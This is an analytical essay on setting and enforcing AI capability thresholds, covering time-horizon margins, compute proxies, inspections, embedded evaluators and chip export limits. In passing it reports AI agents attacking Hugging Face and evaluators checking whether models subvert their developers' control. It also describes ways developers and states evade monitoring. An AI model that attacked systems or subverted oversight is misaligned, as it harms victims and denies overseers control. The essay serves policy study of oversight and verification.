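A new AI model can improve sharply on one test and barely change on another, so an observer who follows only one test can miss a large gain. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of puzzles in which a model must work out a hidden rule from a few coloured grids. Anthropic lists Claude Opus 4.5 at 37.6 per cent and its successor, Opus 4.6, at 68.8 per cent, although it had not trained the new model specifically for these puzzles. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, the same two models scored 80.9 and 80.8 per cent.

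The leap in puzzle scores also didn't match what Anthropic's staff noticed. None of the staff surveyed thought the improvement from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 was larger than the previous one, from Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.5. A sudden rise in one score therefore doesn't necessarily mean a sudden rise in overall capability.

In 2022, Wei and colleagues called skills that small language models lacked and larger ones had "emergent abilities", often with a sharp rise in performance in between. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. For example, a model that got four digits of a five-digit sum right received no credit. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit, much of the sharpness disappeared.

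Gradual improvement at each step of a task can sharply raise the success rate of the whole task. Suppose a cyberattack has ten steps, all of which have to succeed. A model that manages each step 80 per cent of the time completes the attack in about 11 per cent of attempts (0.8 to the power of 10). At 90 per cent per step it completes about 35 per cent, and at 99 per cent it completes about 90 per cent.

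When an AI system suddenly starts to succeed at a multi-step attack, forecasters can treat the jump as an artefact of scoring only the whole attack, because a test of single steps would have shown it coming. The jump is still real for the company under attack, since an attack that completes only nine of its ten steps may do no harm. Thresholds should therefore rely on tests that give partial credit, even where the danger is all or nothing.

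Scoring that gives partial credit may not always warn of a jump in ability. Du and colleagues found in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) that on some tasks, models did no better than random guessing until their errors in predicting text fell below a certain level, even with smooth scoring. Some jumps seem to come from the scoring and others from the models, and a developer can't be sure in advance which kind it will face.

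Unlike gradual growth, a jump in capability would at least give an enforcer a definite event to respond to. But only the people who run the right test would see it, and by then the model would already have crossed the threshold.

### How far below the danger a line has to sit

Testers may learn of a crossing late or underestimate a model, so the threshold has to be set below the level that is dangerous. Stelling and colleagues recommend safety margins for this reason.

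Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a time horizon of 160 hours, about a month of full-time work. Suppose also that the developer tests every three months, that a test may show only half of a model's true horizon, and that better tools and further training later double the horizon. The four-month doubling time for time horizons comes from METR's data, rounded from 131 days.

A model that falls just short of the line today may have a successor that is well past it by the next test. In three months the horizon grows by a factor of 2 to the power of 3/4, or 1.68. Multiplying this by the two allowances gives the margin:

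1.68 × 2 × 2 = 6.7

The line therefore belongs at 160 / 6.7, or about 24 hours. The answer changes a good deal with the assumptions:

| Change to the assumptions | Margin | Where the line belongs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.7 | 24 hours |
| Tests every month | 4.8 | 34 hours |
| Tests every six months | 11.3 | 14 hours |
| Horizon doubles every seven months | 5.4 | 30 hours |
| Later tools multiply the horizon by 5 | 16.8 | 9.5 hours |

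The factor of 5 in the last row would apply if the kernel test's jump from about 8 to 40 hours of human work were typical. More frequent testing would reduce the margin a developer needs, but even continuous testing would leave it at 4, because the two allowances would remain.

The calculation is cautious in assuming the worst case for both later tools and measurement error at once. It still isn't cautious enough, because it leaves out sudden jumps and assumes that the danger level is known. METR's tasks are also mostly about software, so a time horizon is a poor guide to whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

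No practical margin could cover an error as large as the one for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the true horizon could be 24 times the measured one, the line would have to be set at about 2 hours. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had already passed that level, and METR had found it low-risk.

A wide margin creates problems for both the developer and the enforcer. If the horizon doubles every four months, it takes 11 months to grow from 24 to 160 hours. A company or state project that stops at the 24-hour line may therefore give up most of a year of progress with harmless models, which raises both what it could gain by crossing and the penalty needed to deter it. The enforcer has to be willing to punish a developer over a model whose horizon is, on the best estimate, less than a sixth of the dangerous level. Waiting until a model was closer to 160 hours would make the threat easier to justify, but METR's longest task is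 no more than 30 hours long, so nobody could measure with any confidence how close the model had come.

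## What governments and rivals can observe

A developer can at least test its own models, but regulators and rival governments depend on other sources of information. These sources determine q, the chance that an enforcer notices a crossing. Most of them reveal how much computing power a developer has but very little about what its models can do.

### Buildings, electricity and chips

A large data centre is the easiest part of a foreign AI project to find, whether a company or the state owns it. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, draws up to 700 watts, and the rest of the server and the cooling roughly double the power needed per chip. A site with 100,000 of them needs about 140 megawatts, which exceeds the average demand of 100,000 American homes. Analysts can estimate the site's capacity from satellite photographs of the substation and the rows of cooling fans. Construction takes many months,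 so observers have time to notice it.

Governments and rivals can't see what the chips in a data centre are computing. The same site could train a new model, answer customers' questions with an old one or carry out AI research without human involvement. Power readings help a little, because demand from customers tends to follow the time of day, whereas a big training run draws power around the clock, with abrupt swings when thousands of chips pause together. But an operator can smooth out the swings by running filler calculations.

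Sales records are useful because few companies can make advanced AI chips, but the records omit smuggled chips and chips a country makes for itself. Grunewald and Fist (2025) estimated in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. Their median estimate of 140,000 chips would more than fill the site described above.

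Response times could also help confirm where chips are. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that responds to a server within 10 milliseconds, round trip, is at most 1,000 kilometres away. If a chip sold to a firm in Singapore were moved to Beijing, it couldn't respond to a server in Singapore that quickly. The test wouldn't reveal what the chip was doing, though.

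*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* considers the visibility of AI projects probably high at present, because frontier training needs many thousands of advanced chips, but warns that this could change. (The same dependence on chips has led some governments to set limits on computing power.)

### The surprise of DeepSeek-R1

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that cost much less to develop than leading American models and needed less infrastructure. DeepSeek partly credited better algorithms. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised.

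The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold uses R1 as an example in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). He is criticising MAIM, which requires the United States and China to follow each other's progress well enough to know when to intervene. He sees four problems:

- Observers concentrate on computing power, chips and data centres, but progress may come from new algorithms, new model designs or ways of learning from less data.
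- A breakthrough could happen too quickly for a rival to detect it and respond.
- Many organisations develop frontier AI, including at least a dozen in the United States, and some of them work at several sites.
- Spying can itself cause a crisis, and it may bring in secrets that speed up the spying state's own AI projects.

R1 supports the first of these points better than the others. It doesn't show that a project can stay hidden, because DeepSeek released a preview of R1 in November 2024 and published a detailed account of the underlying model in December. A state project that wanted to conceal its progress would publish nothing. R1 also roughly matched a model OpenAI had already released, so the surprise was how cheaply a Chinese company had caught up.

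Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely, but argue that this is true of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They expect states to begin with espionage and later add agreed verification, such as checks on chip locations and AI-assisted inspections of data centres. They also cite projections that an intelligence recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would give rivals time to act.

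This is a fair answer to anyone who blames MAIM for the danger, but it doesn't show that MAIM would work. The threat of sabotage deters only a state that expects its rival to notice its actions. If visibility is poor in every race, every deterrent that relies on visibility is weaker.

### How often an alarm would be right

Arnold worries that the United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake this for a rush to build superintelligence, or might miss a powerful new model design altogether. American intelligence agencies have made both kinds of mistake about Iraq's nuclear programme. They underestimated it before the Gulf War of 1991, and in 2002 they wrongly concluded that Iraq had restarted it.

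Even good monitoring can produce more false alarms than true ones. Suppose there are 20 large AI projects and one of them is over the line. Monitoring catches 80 per cent of projects that are over the line and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the rest. On average it raises 0.8 true alarms (1 × 0.8) and 1.9 false ones (19 × 0.1), so the share of alarms that are right is

0.8 / (0.8 + 1.9) = 0.296

or about 30 per cent. Silence is more informative, since a project that has raised no alarm has only about a 1 per cent chance of being over the line (0.2 / 17.3).

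The share of alarms that are correct depends heavily on how common crossings are. If 10 of the 20 projects had crossed the threshold, 89 per cent of alarms would be correct. Alarms are therefore least reliable when the first project crosses, and that may be when the enforcer has its best chance to stop the others from following.

A single alarm would raise state B's suspicion to just below the 30 per cent at which it attacked in the earlier example of preventive war. In the version where B would lose only 10 by attacking, any alarm would lead it to attack, and about seven in ten of those attacks would hit an innocent project.

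Governments could combine several methods to make up for the limits of each. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study, concluded that states could eventually check compliance with rules on large-scale AI using six largely independent methods. One relies on security features built into chips, two on separate devices attached to the chips, and three on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. The study assumed that the projects being checked would use thousands of high-end chips.

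It matters how many methods have to agree before a state acts. Suppose each of the six catches 40 per cent of crossings and wrongly flags 5 per cent of innocent projects, and that their errors are independent. With one project in 20 over the line, the results are:

| Methods that must raise an alarm | Crossings caught | Innocent projects flagged | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one | 95% | 26% | 16% |
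| At least two | 77% | 3% | 55% |
| At least three | 46% | 0.2% | 91% |

A government that wants to be nearly sure before it sabotages a rival would miss more than half of the crossings. It could respond mildly to weak evidence, for example by requesting an explanation, and keep severe responses for stronger evidence. The table also makes the optimistic assumption that the detection methods are independent. If several methods react to the same large purchase of chips, their agreement is much weaker evidence of a crossing.

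### Spies and insiders

An insider can reveal things that satellites cannot photograph. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, then ran an enormous secret programme through an organisation that officially made vaccines and medicines. Western intelligence badly underestimated the programme until Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. British and American experts visited four of the sites in early 1991, and their hosts still denied the programme existed.

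Employees of AI companies could play a similar role, because they may use models long before customers do. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning about the race toward self-improving AI. A general warning may prompt a regulator to look more closely, but the regulator needs test results or other records to enforce a threshold. Someone who leaks such records from a state project may go to prison.

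Spies can target the records directly. Hendrycks and Khoja describe security at most AI laboratories as remarkably lax. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* says mutual sabotage can work only if security is strong enough to keep AI systems away from non-state groups but weak enough for rival states to see each other's progress. Arnold thinks China has the easier task, because it faces fewer legal restrictions on watching its own citizens and organisations. But leading Chinese companies increasingly release their models openly, so Americans can test them.

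Stolen test results are only as reliable as the tests. A spy who copied METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol would have obtained three very different time horizons. A spy could instead steal the weights so that experts at home could test the model properly, but the spy's government would then have the capability it was trying to monitor. The developer can't easily tell whether a spy wants to monitor the model or acquire it. The developer can also plant false information to appear less advanced, which Arnold considers rational for a state that fears sabotage.

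Botched espionage can also damage relations. The Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 on 1 May 1960, and a summit in Paris collapsed about two weeks later.

### Inspection that reveals too much

Inspectors on site could count chips, read logs and question staff. They might need to check only a few hundred chips. If 1 per cent of the chips at a very large site were training a forbidden model, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95 per cent of the time (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰).

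The inspectors would also need a way to recognise forbidden training. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed that chips should occasionally save a record of the model they are training. An inspector could then check whether the developer's account of its training matched those records. This works only if the inspectors know where all the chips are, and even a perfect match would not show what the finished model can do.

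States often refuse inspection even when they might want the agreement it would make possible. Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain this by a trade-off between transparency and security. Monitoring has to reveal enough to assure each side that the other is complying, but the same information may expose a state's weaknesses to its rival. One of their cases is Iraq after the Gulf War, where Saddam Hussein's government obstructed United Nations inspectors. The government had some reason to worry, since American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on Iraqi security services.

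Suppose an agreement to hold back AI development is worth 50 to each of two states. Either could gain 100 by cheating but would lose 200 if caught, so inspections deter cheating only if they catch it more than half the time. A light inspection catches 30 per cent of cheating and exposes secrets worth 20 to the inspected state. A thorough one catches 60 per cent and exposes secrets worth 70. The light inspection is too weak to deter cheating, and the thorough one exposes secrets worth more than the agreement. The states therefore reach no agreement, though both would prefer one they could verify without exposing such valuable secrets.

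Inspecting AI developers can expose secrets, including algorithms that a rival could copy within weeks. The risk is greater under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states deter each other by threatening to sabotage AI projects, because an inspector who learns how power and cooling reach a data centre also learns how to disable it.

Privacy-preserving methods are meant to reduce the exposure. In one design, a sealed computer runs an agreed check and reports only whether the developer passed, so inspectors never handle the weights or the training data. In the example, a technique that cut the exposure from 70 to 40 would make the thorough inspection acceptable. But each state would have to trust hardware that the other might have tampered with. Baker and colleagues also found in 2025 that many of the necessary technologies did not yet exist or still needed rigorous testing.

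These methods look more promising for limits on training than for limits on ability. A sealed computer could count arithmetic operations, but good elicitation depends on people who try new prompts and tools and adapt to what the model does. They can't do that through a device that only reports pass or fail.

### Evaluators with desks inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow AI progress. As a first step, he committed his company to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

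Anthropic announced its first team of evaluators, from METR, a month later. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic said it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported that six METR employees received office space, company hardware and access to internal tools. They can publish their findings without Anthropic's approval, apart from limited redactions.

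Anthropic withholds a few things from the evaluators, including customer data and the design of its models. It fears leaks of the design because evaluators may also work for other companies, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. If METR thinks a redaction goes too far, it can say so publicly without revealing the content. Anthropic compares the evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits the parallel is imperfect. The biggest difference is probably that bank examiners answer to an authority that can penalise the bank, whereas METR is there by invitation.

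In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for success. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months checking whether models try to subvert their developers' control (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Transluce will spend six weeks assessing the quality of OpenAI's own tests (Transluce, *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). Goodfire studies the inner workings of models, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

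Critics said this fell short of Altman's promise. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI could often approve a team's members and choose which employees they spoke to. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, pointed out that no evaluator could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations had no standards yet and that evaluators could ask to speak to other employees, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

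Apollo Research also can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or the evaluators can establish it independently. But the evaluators can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something, so a refusal would at least be visible. Mowshowitz welcomed the programme but also complained that it did not provide employee-level access, and he seems right on both counts, judging by the published terms.

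Even short visits can be useful. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and three outside researchers investigated. They spent six days on site in total and had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. Four months inside the company should allow a more careful investigation.

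Embedded evaluators could make a regulator much more likely to detect a crossing, provided that someone acts on their findings. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedding evaluators may achieve little if their findings have little influence on development decisions. Legally required audits might give the findings more influence.

Rival governments gain less from evaluators inside AI companies. Wagman, who used to chair Israel's authority against money laundering, points out that evaluators inside American companies can't assure Washington that Beijing is complying with an agreement, or assure Beijing that Washington is. She considers perfect verification impossible and would aim to make cheating detectable and its consequences serious enough to outweigh the gains.

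### Models that only the developer uses

Outsiders can test a model once a company releases it, and months of public use may reveal abilities that the developer missed. METR relied partly on such experience when it judged the risk from Claude Opus 4.6. Outsiders cannot do this with a model that a company uses only internally. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the most severe risks may arise during internal use. It also argues that tests of the final version could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

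METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows the difference that internal models can make. METR spent 11 weeks investigating how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It found that since October 2025, benchmark scores for the company's models had been rising at about 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and it attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

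Three unreleased models, which Anthropic finished training between July and October, were behind the acceleration, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Someone who looked only at released models could still have argued that progress had jumped once and otherwise continued at its old rate, as Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, acknowledges. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, another name for an intelligence recursion.)

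Readers can't check much of the assessment because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this made METR's work harder to verify. He defended the redactions by saying that details of what was driving the speedup were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). Coe and Vaynman's trade-off therefore exists inside a single company too. McCandlish's second reason is hard to dismiss, because if rapid acceleration is the danger, publishing the evidence for it could make it worse.

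A regulator that tests only released models will always be behind a company's best internal ones. Suppose a company keeps each new model to itself for six months while time horizons double every four months. Its best internal model then has nearly three times the time horizon of the one its customers can use (2^1.5 ≈ 2.8). If the penalty also applies only to released models, a company close to the threshold has a reason not to release a model that it can still use to speed up its own research.

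On 5 November, METR also published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered Anthropic's August report. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's models as of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR had seen a private version of the risk report and much other internal data. The public, and any government that relied on published reports, learned of this possible crossing 16 weeks after 15 July. By then, Anthropic had finished training at least two newer models.

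## Drawing the line on something easier to see

Governments can count chips more easily than they can judge what a model is able to do, so some have set thresholds on chips or on the amount of computation the chips perform. With a proxy threshold, a developer knows before it starts whether it will cross the line, and an enforcer has something to measure. But a proxy weakens another condition for deterrence, that nobody can do the unwanted thing without crossing the line. A developer may build a dangerous model below the limit, and most models built above it may be harmless.

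### Counting the arithmetic

The most common proxy is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP. So far, governments have applied it to companies. The European Commission (2025) gives this approximation in its guidelines for AI providers:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of weights in the model, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) it processes in training. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, explains that the 6 is the sum of about two operations per weight to process each token and about four more to work out how to adjust the weight.

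Meta's model Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

A more detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10²⁵, so the shortcut is off by about 6 per cent.

A second method estimates training compute by multiplying the number of chips by their running time, their top speed and the share of that speed they achieved. Meta used 16,384 H100 chips, each capable of roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second. If they averaged 40 per cent of that speed, training took about 67 days. A regulator that knows only the number of chips and the dates can therefore roughly check a company's figure. Erben and colleagues recommend requiring both estimates and investigating models that perform unusually well for the compute their developers report.

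The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider must then notify the Commission, test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and secure it against theft. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set their thresholds at 10²⁶ FLOP, as did a 2023 US executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. Training Llama 3.1 405B took nearly four times the compute of the European threshold, but well below that of the American ones.

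Even this measurement is imprecise. The Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30 per cent, so a company that reports 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP may have used 1.04 × 10²⁵, which is over the 10²⁵ threshold. That error is still far smaller than the 24-fold difference between METR's estimates of a single model's time horizon.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) argues for basing the threshold on training compute. A company can estimate its compute before training begins, and the owner of the data centre can confirm it without seeing the model. The threshold also spares small firms, which can't afford that much computing. The paper proposes compute as a first filter, not as a measure of danger, and wants regulators to use capability tests to decide which safeguards a model needs. That seems sensible for a regulator, but it means that the compute threshold mainly deters companies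 from hiding large models, and the regulator still depends on the tests to deter them from building dangerous ones.

### How the count loses touch with ability

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the amount needed falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Suppose a dangerous ability takes 10²⁶ FLOP today. A developer could reach it with 10²⁵ FLOP in about two years at the slower rate, or in less than seven months at the faster one. To keep covering the same ability, a government would have to keep lowering its compute limit without knowing how fast to lower it.

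DeepSeek's R1 shows how large the gap can become. The model underneath it uses about 37 billion weights for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is a third of the European limit, and the further training that produced R1 added comparatively little. Yet R1 roughly matched a leading OpenAI model. (The Commission can also designate a model below the line as a systemic risk, but then it needs some other evidence about the model.)

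Restricting compute may slow this erosion. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) points out that researchers have to run experiments to find and check more efficient methods, so a country with fewer chips may find fewer such methods.

Computation at the time of use further weakens the link between training compute and ability. A developer can let a finished model reason for longer, or have it produce many answers and choose the best. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in a single pass might take only 10²⁴ in one that makes repeated attempts. This hundredfold reduction is an illustration, and the actual figure will vary by task because repeated attempts help most when something can check the answers. None of the legal thresholds the paper reviews count computation at the time of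 use.

*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes measuring a weighted sum of the logarithms of training compute and compute during use. If compute during use had half the weight of training compute, using 100 times as much on each answer would count the same as using ten times as much in training. A regulator could calculate this for one way of running the model, but customers run models in many ways, and some will start using more compute long after the company has reported its figure. Barnett adds that a dangerous amount of compute during use may need a large cluster of chips, which governments could already be watching.

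A developer can also use distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one and picks up much of its ability. The European Commission tells providers that they need not count the compute used to train the larger model. If a company trains a model with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for its own use and then distils it into one that takes 5 × 10²⁴, the second model is below every threshold mentioned here. The first is far above them, but a law that applies only when a company puts a model on the market might not cover it.

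Finally, a developer can improve a model after its main training run with methods that take little compute. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that these methods can improve a model as much as training it with 5 to 20 times the compute, while fine-tuning usually adds about 1 per cent to the total compute counted.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes the researcher Sara Hooker calling fixed compute thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Heim and Koessler reply that she overlooks what the thresholds are for. A mistake in either direction does little harm if crossing a threshold means filling in forms and running tests. But if it means a ban or sabotage, the enforcer would be punishing developers based on a measure of ability that can be off by a factor of 100.

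Even people who support compute thresholds disagree about whether to raise or lower them. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, but the compute used in the largest training runs has been growing about fourfold a year, so more and more models cross it. Erben and colleagues think compute works best for picking out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and advise the EU to raise its threshold to 10²⁶. France and Germany have also pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. By April 2026 the Commission had not committed to a change, although observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months (Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). Raising the threshold would keep the regulator's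 workload manageable, but it would also release models from scrutiny even though they are no less capable than before.

### Limits on chips and data centres

A government can limit the equipment instead of the training run. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) distinguishes the total number of operations from the speeds of a cluster and of the connections between its chips, both of which matter for large training runs. A limit on speed applies as soon as someone builds the cluster, so an enforcer can act before training starts.

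Barnett, who works at MIRI, describes a regime that would combine several such limits and bind states as well as companies. States would prohibit training above a set amount of compute and move every cluster above a certain size into monitored data centres. They would track new chips from the factory onwards and restrict research that would make the limits easier to evade.

An H100 running at 40 per cent of its top speed for a year performs about 1.3 × 10²² floating-point operations (FLOP). A state that limited unmonitored sites to 100 of these chips would hold each site to about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP a year. But ten such sites working together could exceed 10²⁵ if developers learned to train one model over slow connections without losing much efficiency. And if algorithms became ten times more efficient, a single site could do what now takes ten. In response, Barnett suggests lowering the size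 limit or restricting the memory of unmonitored clusters, and perhaps having internet providers look for suspicious data traffic. Each measure would subject more ordinary computing to inspection.

Limits on size also do little to control a model that already exists. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running a copy takes only a few. Barnett thinks that states could probably never verify that a rival had deleted every copy of a catastrophically dangerous model, and that a regime therefore has to prevent such models from being trained.

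In *How to not build AGI*, Aguirre (2025) compares large amounts of computing to enriched uranium, since both are scarce, expensive and possible to account for. Chip makers can also build the limit into the chips themselves. A chip could be made to connect only with chips on an approved list, which would cap the size of a cluster. It could also stop after a set number of operations until its user obtained a new licence. These limits would deter by denial, making a violation harder without anyone having to respond. They wouldn't restrict chips already sold without them, though, and a state would have to trust that its rival hadn't found a way around them.

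### Limits on what AI systems do

Another option is to forbid certain acts. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* proposes banning AI systems from copying themselves without authorisation or breaking into computer systems, among other things. It says each line should be clear, obviously justified and valid everywhere, but acknowledges that some of its own examples fall short. Whether a system has "advised" someone on a weapon of mass destruction, for instance, depends on what that person already knew and meant to do.

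A threshold could be based on an act, which can leave evidence that an ability alone doesn't. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, for example, the attack had a known victim and date. But an AI system that breaks into a company already has the ability to do it, so a threshold based on the act comes too late to stop a developer from building that ability.

Fully automated AI research is an activity too, and the one that defenders of MAIM most want states to forbid. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 people and interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Eleven worked or had worked at a frontier AI company, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and non-profits. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks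 from AI.

The researchers were nevertheless split over whether red lines were a good response. A forecaster at a non-profit said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the intelligence explosion people worry about. For example, a limit on the share of experiments that AI systems may start would be easy to check, but a laboratory could comply by having one person request experiments a thousand at a time.

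Other participants objected to the timing. One said a line drawn too early could hold back useful work, while a line drawn too late would be useless when people needed it. A researcher at a frontier company thought developers might reach a forbidden level of automation, find it "not that big of a deal" and regret having banned further progress. Another participant at a frontier company thought it would be a nightmare to verify that anyone was following the rules. Secrecy would make verification harder, and half of the 20 participants who gave a clear view expected companies to keep models capable of AI research for internal use.

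Field and colleagues write that almost all participants favoured transparency measures, such as compulsory reports on how far a company had automated its research, though only five clearly said they preferred such measures to fixed thresholds. Reports would help an enforcer notice when a company crosses a threshold, but they don't determine what should happen next.

The sample was small and not random. Ten participants came through professional contacts or other participants' recommendations, and only one in seven of those invited took part. One author alone developed the categories for analyzing the answers, and an AI model sorted the answers for some of the figures. The study is therefore better evidence of which objections experts raise than of how many experts hold them. The forecaster's objection doesn't depend on the sample. Compute thresholds support it, because they are the most concrete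 lines available but miss much of what determines a model's ability.

### Chips designed to stay under a limit

A company given an exact limit may design a product to stay under it, as Nvidia did with the American export rules for AI chips. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of chips that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more and also scored at least 4,800 on a performance measure (trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each value). Nvidia's A100 met both conditions. Within weeks Nvidia was offering the A800, which was just as fast at arithmetic but exchanged data more slowly. It later modified the more powerful H100 in the same way.

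In October 2023 the government dropped the condition about connections and tightened the limits on performance, including performance per unit of chip area. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scored just under the new limit of 2,400 that applied to chips of its density:

| Chip | Performance score | Connection speed (GB/s) | Position when introduced or first restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Restricted in 2022 |
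| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | Below the 2022 limit on connections |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | Restricted in 2022 |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | Below the 2022 limit on connections |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | Below the 2023 limit on performance |

The rules did deter Nvidia from openly selling China the chips they covered. They were less successful at their purpose, holding back Chinese AI. DeepSeek trained R1's base model on 2,048 H800s. The H20 was much slower than the H100 at arithmetic, but it could read its memory faster, which made it well suited to running finished models. The limit didn't cover memory speed, and running models was about to become more valuable because of models that reason at length before they answer.

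The government also adjusted. In December 2023 the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, warned that if a company redesigned a chip around a particular cut-off and the chip enabled China to do AI, she would restrict it the very next day. In effect, she added a vague threat to a precise limit, so a design just below the limit was no longer safe from restriction. But the United States did not require a licence for the H20 until April 2025, when Nvidia had already been selling the chip for more than a year, and it let sales resume a few months later.

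We have less evidence so far that companies train models to fall just below a compute limit. One way to do this is to combine a large model with several slightly smaller ones and report only the compute of the largest, but Erben and colleagues found no evidence that this was becoming common. Few companies publish their training compute, though, so outsiders would struggle to spot a cluster of models just under 10²⁵ FLOP. The incentive is also weak at present. Nvidia stood to lose its sales of advanced chips to China, whereas a company that passes the European limit may keep training and selling its model if it meets the extra duties. If governments replaced those duties with a ban, developers would have a much stronger reason to redesign their training.

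The law already offers some starting points. Under the European guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. Three companies could each add 30 per cent of the original compute in turn, nearly doubling the total, without any of them passing that mark. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) examines such gaps and recommends ways to close them. However, Erben and colleagues warn that each new definition gives developers an incentive to comply technically while evading its purpose.

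### An earlier line

In his essay for MIRI, Abecassis argues that states should deter each other at a much earlier stage than fully automated AI research. He would draw the line at the manufacture of advanced chips, or at the concentration of computing power in data centres. Both are easier to monitor, and a state that acted at that point would have more time and a better chance of making the project fail.

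Chip-making is probably the best place to draw such a line. Barnett notes that a handful of factories produce nearly all high-end AI chips, and that these factories depend on a few suppliers for memory and for the machines that print the circuits. New manufacturing processes have taken decades to mature, so a secret rival industry is unlikely to appear soon. Finding chips after they have been sold is much harder.

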